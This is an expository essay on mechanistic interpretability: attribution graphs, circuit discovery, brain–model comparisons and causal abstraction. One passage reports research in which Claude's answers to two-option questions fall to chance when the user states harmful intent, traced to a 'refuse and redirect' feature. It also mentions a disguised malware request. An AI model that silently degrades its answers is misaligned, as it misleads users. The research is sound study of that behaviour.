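Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node. The total is 5, and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained. The completeness score averages the explained share over the whole graph, with more weight on the parts that influence the output most. On one example prompt, it was 0.80. A stricter score, which counts only paths from the prompt to the output that don't depend on an error node, was 0.61. The stricter score is lower because gaps compound along a path. If each of two steps is 80% explained, the two together are only 64% explained.

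The last stage is pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the interesting ones. They did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain.

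### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first represent the state as Texas and then find its capital.

The graph contained both kinds of route. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. These two groups together activate features that promote "Austin". In the shortcut, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

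A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the longer route in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

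The swap is the most convincing of these tests because it shows that Claude uses the intermediate step and that other states can fill the same role. The changes inside the model are weaker evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues held the earlier layers at chosen values during each test, which forced some features to change as the graph predicted. They therefore rely mainly on the changes in Claude's answers.

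### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Many of the failures involve attention. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain them. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows the letter B being copied from the right answer but not how the model chose that answer.

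Error nodes can also hide the important steps. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. But the graph consisted almost entirely of error nodes at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The features came from training on more ordinary text, so the method may be least reliable on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

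Even when a graph looks complete, the replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against using the graphs to certify that a model is safe. A graph that shows nothing worrying is only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

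### Why Claude gives wrong answers to a suspicious user

By late 2025, researchers at Anthropic could also break attention down into interactions between pairs of features. They used this method to study a safety-related behavior and reported the work in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of early results that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy dropped to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so Claude was not reliably choosing the wrong option. If it had been deliberately misleading the user, one might expect its accuracy to be well below 50%.

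A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the threat did not usually change which answer the model represented as correct. But the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the right option. This ruled out the possibility that the model selected the right option as usual and a later component flipped it.

The interference came from two kinds of feature. One detects harmful content in the prompt. The other, "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary conversations when Claude declines a harmful request and offers something else. When both are active, they make these heads attend less to the harmful content, which competes with the normal pull toward the correct answer.

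This can change the answer. To use made-up numbers, suppose the right option gains 3 points for being correct and loses 2.5 for being associated with harm, while the wrong option gains 1 and loses 0.2. The wrong option wins, 0.8 to 0.5, although the right option would have won 3 to 1 without the deductions. In the real model, when the researchers suppressed the single "refuse and redirect" feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

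This is a better explanation than steering alone, because it identifies how the feature has its effect and rules out two plausible alternatives. But it is incomplete, because suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answers, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that several layers contribute to detecting harm, and they couldn't explain how error terms interacted with the refusal feature. They found signs of a similar mechanism when users ask for a medical diagnosis or a fake invoice, but they haven't studied those cases in the same depth.

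### Other parts take over

To find out what a component does, researchers often remove it, but other components may then do its job. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they removed all the name movers at once, but the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead.

Only four of the eight most important backup heads had closely resembled name movers before the removal, so their role would not have been obvious from the intact model. Zebra finches took hours or days to recover from a brain lesion, but the backup heads take over within a single run of the model, with no change to its weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

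Because of backups, a circuit can reproduce a behavior and still be a poor basis for predicting what will happen when something changes. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either is enough to produce a gap of 3.5. A researcher who finds only the first will see that it reproduces the behavior perfectly. She'll expect removing it from the model to reduce the gap to zero, but the gap will stay at 3.5.

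Wang and colleagues used this idea to test whether their own circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average gap, C is the circuit, M is the full model and K is the set of heads removed. The difference was small when K was random or contained only one type of head. But a search for the most damaging sets found some with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap, so for those removals the circuit was almost useless as a guide to the model.

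### One behavior, several circuits

To explain a circuit, a researcher has to identify both which parts are involved and what procedure they carry out. Often neither has a unique answer. For example, a network that should respond when exactly one of A and B is present could check for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures give the same answer in all four possible cases, so only the intermediate steps can distinguish them. In a large network, a researcher may be able to find a set of neurons to fit each procedure.

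Stricter tests can still leave more than one candidate circuit. Wang and colleagues required a circuit to reproduce the behavior, include every part the model uses and contain no unnecessary parts. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, showed that a circuit can meet all three requirements, as the paper defines them, even when it contains a smaller circuit that also meets them.

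Automated methods also often return different circuits for the same task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew new samples from their test prompts and ran the search again. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and found an average of 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each have about that overlap if they share 72.

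Part of this instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced it by improving how the search scores each connection. But they also found differences that seem to come from the model itself. They studied how GPT-2 Small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects in sentences built on different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. In one case, they used a circuit found on one sentence to try to push the model toward plural verbs in another, but the model favored singular verbs instead.

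Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping that these would use the same circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but in one of the main comparisons, the circuits for unrelated tasks did too. The models may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

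Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined circuits that models use to rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the circuit found after rewording the instruction had a 74.9% overlap with the original. Keeping the original wording but using different data gave 65–70%, so the rewording made no noticeable difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GPT-2 Small result, which came from a much smaller model and a bigger change, a new sentence structure. How far a circuit generalizes probably has to be tested case by case.

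The problem can arise even for a single prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports cases in which a standard search found no working circuit for a prompt, but circuits found on paraphrases of it reproduced the model's performance on the original. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model has no small circuit for the task.

### Too many combinations to check

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by checking every possible circuit, but the number of possible circuits grows too fast as components are added. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, which comes to 1,048,576 for 20 components, about 67 million for the 26 heads in Wang's circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small.

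In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a method could find circuits in general without checking every possible circuit, and proved that many versions of the problem are intractable. Proofs of this kind start from a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard, such as finding a large group of people in a social network who all know one another, and show how to turn any example of it into a question about circuits. A method that quickly found circuits in every neural network would also solve the original problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported a proof that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

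These worst-case results show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the networks people train, which may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by following connections backward, without trying every subset. Some automated methods can score every connection in a model after running it forward twice and backward once.

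Such shortcuts usually come with no guarantee that the circuit they return is the smallest or the only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. This is consistent with the hardness results if the guarantees cover a narrower question or the method is allowed to be slow.

### Beyond a single prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and graphs are hard to combine because the same step may involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

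They had more success with arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one set of features to work out that the answer ends in 5 and others to estimate its size, then combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, so it still got the approximate size right but got the last digit wrong. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that most of the connections among the relevant features made sense. But they could check each feature on every possible problem, and nobody can list every possible case of refusal or deception to do the same.

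Another approach is to divide up the model's weights instead of its activations, as in the VPD method that Linsefors cites. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the same parts could help explain the model's behavior on many different prompts. Researchers would still have to work out which parts act together on a given prompt.

In long conversations, the amount of data is a more basic problem. If 100 features are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 100,000 feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. That would leave about 100 features to read for the entire reply.

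They tried this on an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, the model wrongly answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the most active turn-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another AI model, used as a judge, chose the turn-level features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for telling turns apart. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-level features and 95% of the time with ordinary features, whose descriptions often contain specific words from the text.

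Averaging also discards the order of events. If one feature is active early in a turn and another late, the average over the turn is the same as if the order were reversed, unless the later activations contain information about the earlier ones. A turn-level feature could help a researcher find the reply in which a model went wrong, but she would still need to examine individual tokens to see what led to the mistake.

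## How far does the comparison between brains and models hold?

Neuroscientists would recognize many of the problems researchers have met in language models, such as units that respond to unrelated things, backup parts that take over, and several circuits that produce one behavior. The methods overlap too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to read brain scans. Some of the findings also look alike. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge with cells in the human brain that respond to the Sydney Opera House or to the actress Jennifer Aniston.

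None of this shows that language models work like brains. Researchers have matched activity in language models with activity in people's brains, but *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) attributes the similarity largely to "functional fitting" and notes that nobody has established a structural correspondence. The comparison can still be useful if behavior is hard to explain from the parts for some of the same reasons in both. Judging whether it is requires looking at how brains and models differ.

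### What researchers can do with a model but not with a brain

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed reasons his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise, and collect more data later if he missed something. He has the strength and sign of every connection, which a connectome doesn't supply. He can switch off any neuron or rewrite the weights. In one project, Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model.

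Different researchers can also study exactly the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector. Two labs can't share a mouse neuron this way, and the lab that found it loses access when the animal dies or the electrode comes out. Olah was glad not to have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment, though he thought people should consider whether networks might someday deserve moral concern.

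Experiments are much cleaner on models than on brains because models can be copied exactly. A researcher can run a model twice on the same text, changing one activation the second time, and any difference in its scores for the next token must come from that change. A brain's response can vary even when the experiment is identical. Model researchers can also swap in a representation from another input, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced "Texas" with "California". Such swaps are often technically infeasible in a brain, according to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

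Two of Olah's advantages are weaker for language models than for the image models he studied. An image model reuses the same neuron at every position in a picture, so he counted only about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. A person can study 1,000 neurons one at a time. A language model reuses its weights at every token, but Llama-3.1-8B still has about 459,000 distinct neurons.

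The other is feature visualization, which starts with random noise and adjusts it until the image strongly activates a neuron. Olah argued that if a complete dog's head appears, the neuron must be detecting the whole head and not just an ear. The method is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. Even for images, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results can be only weakly related to what the network computes.

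Access also depends on who is doing the research, since outsiders who reach a model only through a company's interface can't see its activations.

### How the objects themselves differ

Easier access doesn't necessarily make a model easier to explain. Some of the other differences favor the brain.

| | Brain | Language model | What it implies for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | A noisy sample of neurons | Every activation | Missing recordings can't explain the gap in models |
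| Connections | Partial maps, with most strengths unknown | Every weight | A complete map is not enough |
| Repeats | No two trials or animals are identical | Exact copies | Causes are easier to isolate in models |
| Units | Cells with complex chemistry | Simple calculations | Models have fewer hidden processes |
| Origin | Evolution, development and learning | Training toward a known objective | The objective helps, but doesn't reveal what the model learned |
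| Activity over time | Continuous, with many loops | One pass through the layers per token, with text fed back | Models are easier to follow within a pass, but long replies need many passes |
| Anatomy | Areas, cell types and physical layout | Layers and attention heads, with little to mark out smaller parts | Model researchers have to find the parts first |

Artificial neurons are simple, so studying them avoids some of the difficulties that worm researchers face, such as signals that bypass the wiring. But He and colleagues suggest that this simplicity may also make it harder to separate an algorithm from its implementation. The separation may be easier in brains because cells offer many ways to carry out the same algorithm.

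Interpretability researchers know a network's training objective, which gives them an advantage over neuroscientists, who have to infer what a circuit is for. However, a network can learn something other than what its developers intended. He et al. give the example of image networks trained to recognize objects, which relied heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. A researcher who assumed that the networks recognized objects as people do would look for the wrong algorithm.

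Biologists have a different advantage in shared ancestry. They study model organisms such as mice and flies partly to learn about other species. In November 2026, Marc Coutanche argued in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that artificial networks should not be called model organisms, because doing so disregards the explanatory power of a shared evolutionary history. A circuit in a mouse may have a counterpart in a human because both species inherited it. There is no such reason to expect a language model's circuit to have a counterpart in a brain, although two language models may resemble each other because they learned from similar text.

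The way a system learns can also affect how easily researchers can separate it into parts. Training adjusts all of a model's weights to reduce a single measure of error, so a function can be spread across many layers. Learning in the brain may depend more on local signals. If it does, He and colleagues suggest, the brain may develop more specialized parts, which would make its functions easier to locate than a model's.

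Models are easier to follow than brains in one respect, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while a model processes a token. Later tokens can draw on what the model computed for earlier ones, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as text and then reads it. In a brain, activity circulates continuously within and between areas, so silencing one area disturbs everything that depends on it, and the disturbance may return to where it started. Over a long reply, though, a model goes through hundreds of passes, and a mistake in an early pass can influence all the later ones.

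The lack of anatomy is probably the biggest disadvantage of models. Neuroscientists know of an area that responds selectively to faces and a network of regions specialized for language. Studies of people with brain damage show that someone can lose language and still navigate, do mathematics and reason. The face area and language regions are much larger than the mesoscale, but researchers can use them to decide where to look. In a model, someone could shuffle the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the model computes, so a neuron's position within the layer gives no clue to what it does. Researchers therefore have to work out which neurons or directions belong together, which is why so much of the argument about models concerns what their parts are.

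Some researchers try to build the missing anatomy into a network, for example by giving its neurons positions in a simulated three-dimensional space and letting training organize them under physical constraints. This may make networks easier to interpret, but it doesn't help with existing models trained without such anatomy.

### If nothing is hidden, why does the gap remain?

Missing data can't be the only cause of the explanation gap, because the gap persists even when the data are complete or nearly so. Researchers have nearly complete data on language models, yet Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the microprocessor study, complete recordings of the chip also did not reveal how it worked.

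Neuroscientists still need more data. Peptide signals in the worm had effects that no one could have predicted from the wiring map, and only new measurements revealed them. But if brains resemble models in the relevant ways, filling every such gap in the data would still leave something to explain.

Data on models is incomplete too, since it doesn't cover inputs that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and no laboratory could test them all, however good its access to the model. Researchers need a rule that holds beyond the cases they have tested to predict behavior on the rest, and more recordings of the tested cases won't necessarily provide one.

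Another possible explanation is that interpretability is younger. *Understanding Large Language Models* calls it a young field that is far behind its aims, and neuroscientists have had many more decades to develop their methods. This explanation is hard to rule out because the fields also differ in their data, which is complete for interpretability researchers but not for neuroscientists.

Some evidence supports the explanation that the field is young. The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in March 2025 couldn't explain attention, but by the end of that year its researchers could trace some of the interactions behind it. AI agents can now run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, so the field may do many years' worth of work quickly.

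Time alone won't remove other obstacles. If two mechanisms give the same results on every test a researcher runs, repeating those tests for another decade won't distinguish them. The microprocessor is also some evidence against the idea that the field only needs more time, because the methods that failed on it were well established. That evidence isn't decisive, since a single project is a poor substitute for decades of work by a whole field.

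Interpretability's youth as a field doesn't support the idea that the gap is only a lack of data. If researchers need more time, they need it to develop better concepts and methods rather than to collect more recordings. If the gap exists because the field is young, it should soon narrow as explanations extend from narrow tasks to the broader behavior of large models. If another decade of much faster work still produces mainly accounts of single prompts, the field's youth will look like a much less plausible explanation.

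*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) is an attendee's account of Olah's talk at the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. Olah argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, so if researchers can't understand models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee mostly agreed with the reasoning but thought it missed the point for an audience that wanted to understand animals. An openly antagonistic question drew applause.

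His argument is strong if access is the main obstacle, but weaker if anatomy or local learning makes brains easier to divide into parts. Researchers worked out much of the fly's compass with far less access than they have to any language model, helped by the circuit's ring-shaped layout. Failing to understand language models would be discouraging for neuroscience, but it wouldn't show that every brain circuit is beyond understanding.

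### What interpretability researchers could borrow

Several groups have argued that AI interpretability should learn from neuroscience's mistakes. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object mainly to studies that locate a part and treat that as an explanation. They cite work on a GPT model in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not reliably show where to intervene to change it. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood better what each part did only after they had proposed the steps that the task would require.

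Vilas and colleagues recommend using Marr's levels, with an extra level for the basic operations from which an algorithm is built. They illustrate this with a model that completes "The capital of France is". The computational problem is to take a subject and a relation and return the matching fact. In a simplified version of their candidate algorithm, "France" raises the scores of things associated with France, "capital" raises the scores of capitals, and the highest total wins:

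| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| wine | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A model's basic operation might be a lookup, in which one vector matches a pattern and a paired vector supplies the associated information. The implementation would then be the neurons or attention heads that hold those pairs. Each level limits what can be true at the others, so a researcher who found the right neurons but no sign of the lookup would have to revise the account.

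They also want severe tests, ones that a false explanation would probably fail. One way to develop such tests is to try a method on a system whose design is known and see whether it rejects wrong accounts. They are skeptical of building explanations entirely from the bottom up, and repeat a verdict that ambitious brain-mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". Their skepticism is partly because a neural part rarely corresponds to exactly one step in an algorithm, and partly because researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to choose what to record and compare.

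He et al. (2024) take a similar view, using deception as their example. At the computational level, a researcher would define what counts as lying and find out which situations lead to it. At the algorithmic level, the researcher would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to mislead, and whether it deceives in one way or several. Only then would the researcher look for the circuits responsible. He et al. thought that most interpretability work had concentrated on implementation and relatively neglected the computational level. Krakauer et al. made a similar point about neuroscience.

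Ba suggests that both fields study puzzles and games, which are more structured than natural behavior but less restrictive than a typical laboratory task. Their clear rules would narrow down the algorithms that a brain or a model could be using. Studying these tasks would also help address the worry that activity looks simple only because the experiment is simple. However, an explanation of how a model solves a puzzle might not apply to its conversations with users.

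In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a more general set of checks. They start from the premise that every finding depends on how someone measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of neuron, feature, circuit or population as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
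4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Find out what stays the same when conditions change, then reconsider the original choice of part.

The last principle adds the most to the cases already described. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm behind a circuit stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. They report a similar result for sparse autoencoders, whose unstable features occupy much the same subspace in each training run. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ from (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), but both pairs span the same plane, which a researcher would miss by comparing only the individual directions.

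Samuel Gershman, a Harvard professor who studies learning and memory, is less hopeful about borrowing. In The Transmitter's *Trading places* (2026), he describes the fields as exchanging aims, with neuroscientists increasingly interested in prediction and machine learning researchers in causal explanation. He defines a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches, so a patient's headaches might predict relief. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away but the relief remains, so headaches no longer predict relief, while dopamine levels would still predict it.

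By this standard, he argues, neuroscience's tools can mislead in both fields. Experiments on artificial networks show that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network, and that a description with few dimensions can work on the training data but fail on new data. Neuroscientists use the same methods on brains, where such mistakes are harder to detect. He thinks they keep using these methods largely because nobody has devised anything better.

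Gershman and Vilas disagree about how much neuroscience has solved, but their advice is compatible. Neuroscientists have learned a lot about which inferences fail, and interpretability researchers can use that knowledge now. There is much less evidence that neuroscience has a finished method for explaining a large network. A researcher can use Hu's principles, for example, to see what is missing from an explanation, but not to work out how to find it.

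### What neuroscientists have taken from work on models

Artificial networks can also help neuroscience. Lindsay (2022) argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools identify what they are looking for, and should test them on artificial networks. The microprocessor study was based on the same idea, but artificial networks, unlike a microprocessor, learn and are at least roughly similar to brains.

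Researchers can also use models to decide what to look for in animals. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes a project in which researchers trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object. Some of the agents' neurons represented expected reward or which action to take, and silencing them showed that they mattered for the task. The researchers then recorded and disrupted neural activity in mice, and confirmed that similar representations emerged and played a role there. Lindsay warns that a mechanism found in a model is only indirect evidence for the same mechanism in a brain, so the mouse experiments were essential.

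Sparse methods are now common to both fields, although the influence runs in more than one direction. Ba and his collaborators published a method called DUNL in 2025 for neurons that carry several signals at once. He notes that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models only after his team had begun this work. DUNL describes a neuron's activity as a sum of a few response shapes, each with its own timing and strength. In simplified form:

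activity(t) = a₁h₁(t − t₁) + a₂h₂(t − t₂) + …

Here each h is a response shape, its t is when the response occurs and its a is how strong it is.

Decomposition has been used, for example, on the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond both to how noticeable an event is and to how valuable it is. Suppose the noticeability signal is (4, 2, 0) over three moments and the value signal is (0, 1, 3). A small reward might produce one unit of each, giving (4, 3, 3), while a large reward produces one unit of the first and two of the second, giving (4, 4, 6). Total activity rises only from 10 to 14, but the decomposition shows that the value signal has doubled. As with a language model, someone still has to name the components, and Ba leaves open whether they are the neuron's real ones.

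Neuroscientists have also started to bring AI's explanation gap into their own field by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on large recordings of neural activity. In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), Anthony Zador describes researchers who fitted a sparse autoencoder to one of these transformers to find out what it had learned from images of active neurons. He worries that such networks will predict the brain without making it easier to understand.

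To illustrate the danger, he cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces acting on the planets, the results were nonsense, and different subsets of the data implied different laws of gravity. Vafa's team could recognize the failure because they had generated the orbits from Newton's laws. A neuroscientist with an equally accurate model of the motor cortex has no such laws to check it against, and would have to explain the model as well as the cortex.

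## When does a coarse description count as an explanation?

Some coarse descriptions leave out almost everything and still explain very well. A liter of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could track them all. Yet an engineer can work out the pressure on the container from a short law:

pressure × volume = n × R × temperature

Here n is the amount of gas, R is a constant, and the temperature is measured from absolute zero. If a piston halves the volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles.

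The gas law works because very many arrangements of molecules share the same volume and temperature, and almost all of them produce the same pressure. The coarse variables also predict one another, so the engineer never has to go back to the molecules. Many summaries don't contain enough information to predict their own next values. Suppose a system consists of two numbers, (a, b), that trade places every second. Their sum predicts its own next value because trading places doesn't change it. But a alone doesn't predict its next value, since a is 1 in both (1, 5) and (1, 2), and a second later it is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

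Even the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, or close to the point where the gas turns liquid, because the size of the molecules and the attraction between them start to matter. Physicists know roughly where this happens. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact and researchers try to group them into a few larger ones. For a network, nobody knows in advance which grouping will work or where it will stop working.

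### Must an explanation show the parts?

Philosophers disagree about how much a law like this explains on its own. Carl Craver and other mechanists hold that explaining something means showing the parts that produce it and how they are organized. Van Bree, who applies this view to neuroscience, adds that the account must describe how the system actually works, not just how it could work. By this standard, an algorithm that imitates a person's behavior but could run only on gears doesn't explain that behavior, because a brain couldn't run it.

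Van Bree's standard excludes a lot of good research. Suppose scientists find four brain regions that deal in turn with the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of a sentence, and show that stimulating each region disrupts its own step. They would know where and when the brain processes language. Van Bree calls this stage "premechanistic", because it doesn't show how the cells in any region carry out their step.

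The opposing view is that a higher-level account can explain better because it drops irrelevant detail. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg won't go through a round hole as wide as the peg's side. Someone could in principle calculate from the position of every atom that the peg won't fit, but it is more helpful to know that both objects are rigid and the peg's corners stick out too far. That explanation applies to both wood and steel, and it shows what would have to change for the peg to fit.

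*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar argument about minds, that even unlimited access to a brain's activity wouldn't explain thought without an account of what that activity computes.

Mechanists and their opponents both judge an explanation partly by whether we can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. They disagree about when a researcher can stop adding detail. Mechanists worry that an account that ignores the parts may describe a procedure the system doesn't use. Their opponents reply that once we know the account is true of the system, adding the parts may not improve it. Either way, researchers need to show that their simple account is true of the complicated system they are studying.

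### Causal abstraction and the interchange test

Causal abstraction is a formal relation meant to capture this. It holds between a detailed model, such as a neural network, and a simple one, such as a short algorithm, if interventions on the two give matching results. In slightly simplified notation:

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

L is the detailed model, H is the simple one, and i is a change to L. The function ω translates that change into a change to H, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. For the gas, i could be heating a sealed container with a flame, which speeds up the molecules, and ω(i) would be a rise in temperature from 300 to 330 kelvin. The gas law then predicts a 10% rise in pressure, which should match the rise the molecules produce.

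Researchers test for this relation in a network with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the activity at one location from the source run into the base run. Then they make the same swap in the simple model and compare the outputs. Lindsey and colleagues did an experiment of this kind when they swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Using that 9 as S in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether a certain location in the network holds S, researchers copy its activity from the source run into the base run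 and check whether the network outputs 12.

A single success is weak evidence, though. A location that held a + c would also give 12, since 4 + 6 from the source and 2 from the base add up to 12. A different source input separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
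| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source, so a computer could check them all. If every pair matches, and a similar test shows that another location carries c, the account holds for this network. For most tasks, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, and they report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs on which the network and the simple model agree.

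Real networks usually match a coarse description less closely than the example does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examined a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Its candidate accounts, which resembled the rows of the table, were only partly faithful to the model.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on language. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, in sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The correct labels came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. A network based on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, got 88% of the hardest test right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the same steps. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.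 This fits the idea that BERT succeeded because it had learned something like the algorithm, but the comparison covers only two networks.

Unlike a probe, a swap tests whether the network uses the information at a location. That location can be a set of neurons or a set of directions in the activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural procedure is to check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that held the results for each pair. But when they rotated the axes of the activation space, they found the results along the new axes, and the procedure passed the swap test.

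### What a good score leaves open

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the simple model's final output and ignores its variables and the connections among them. *PLOT* (2026) adds that a high score supports an account on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

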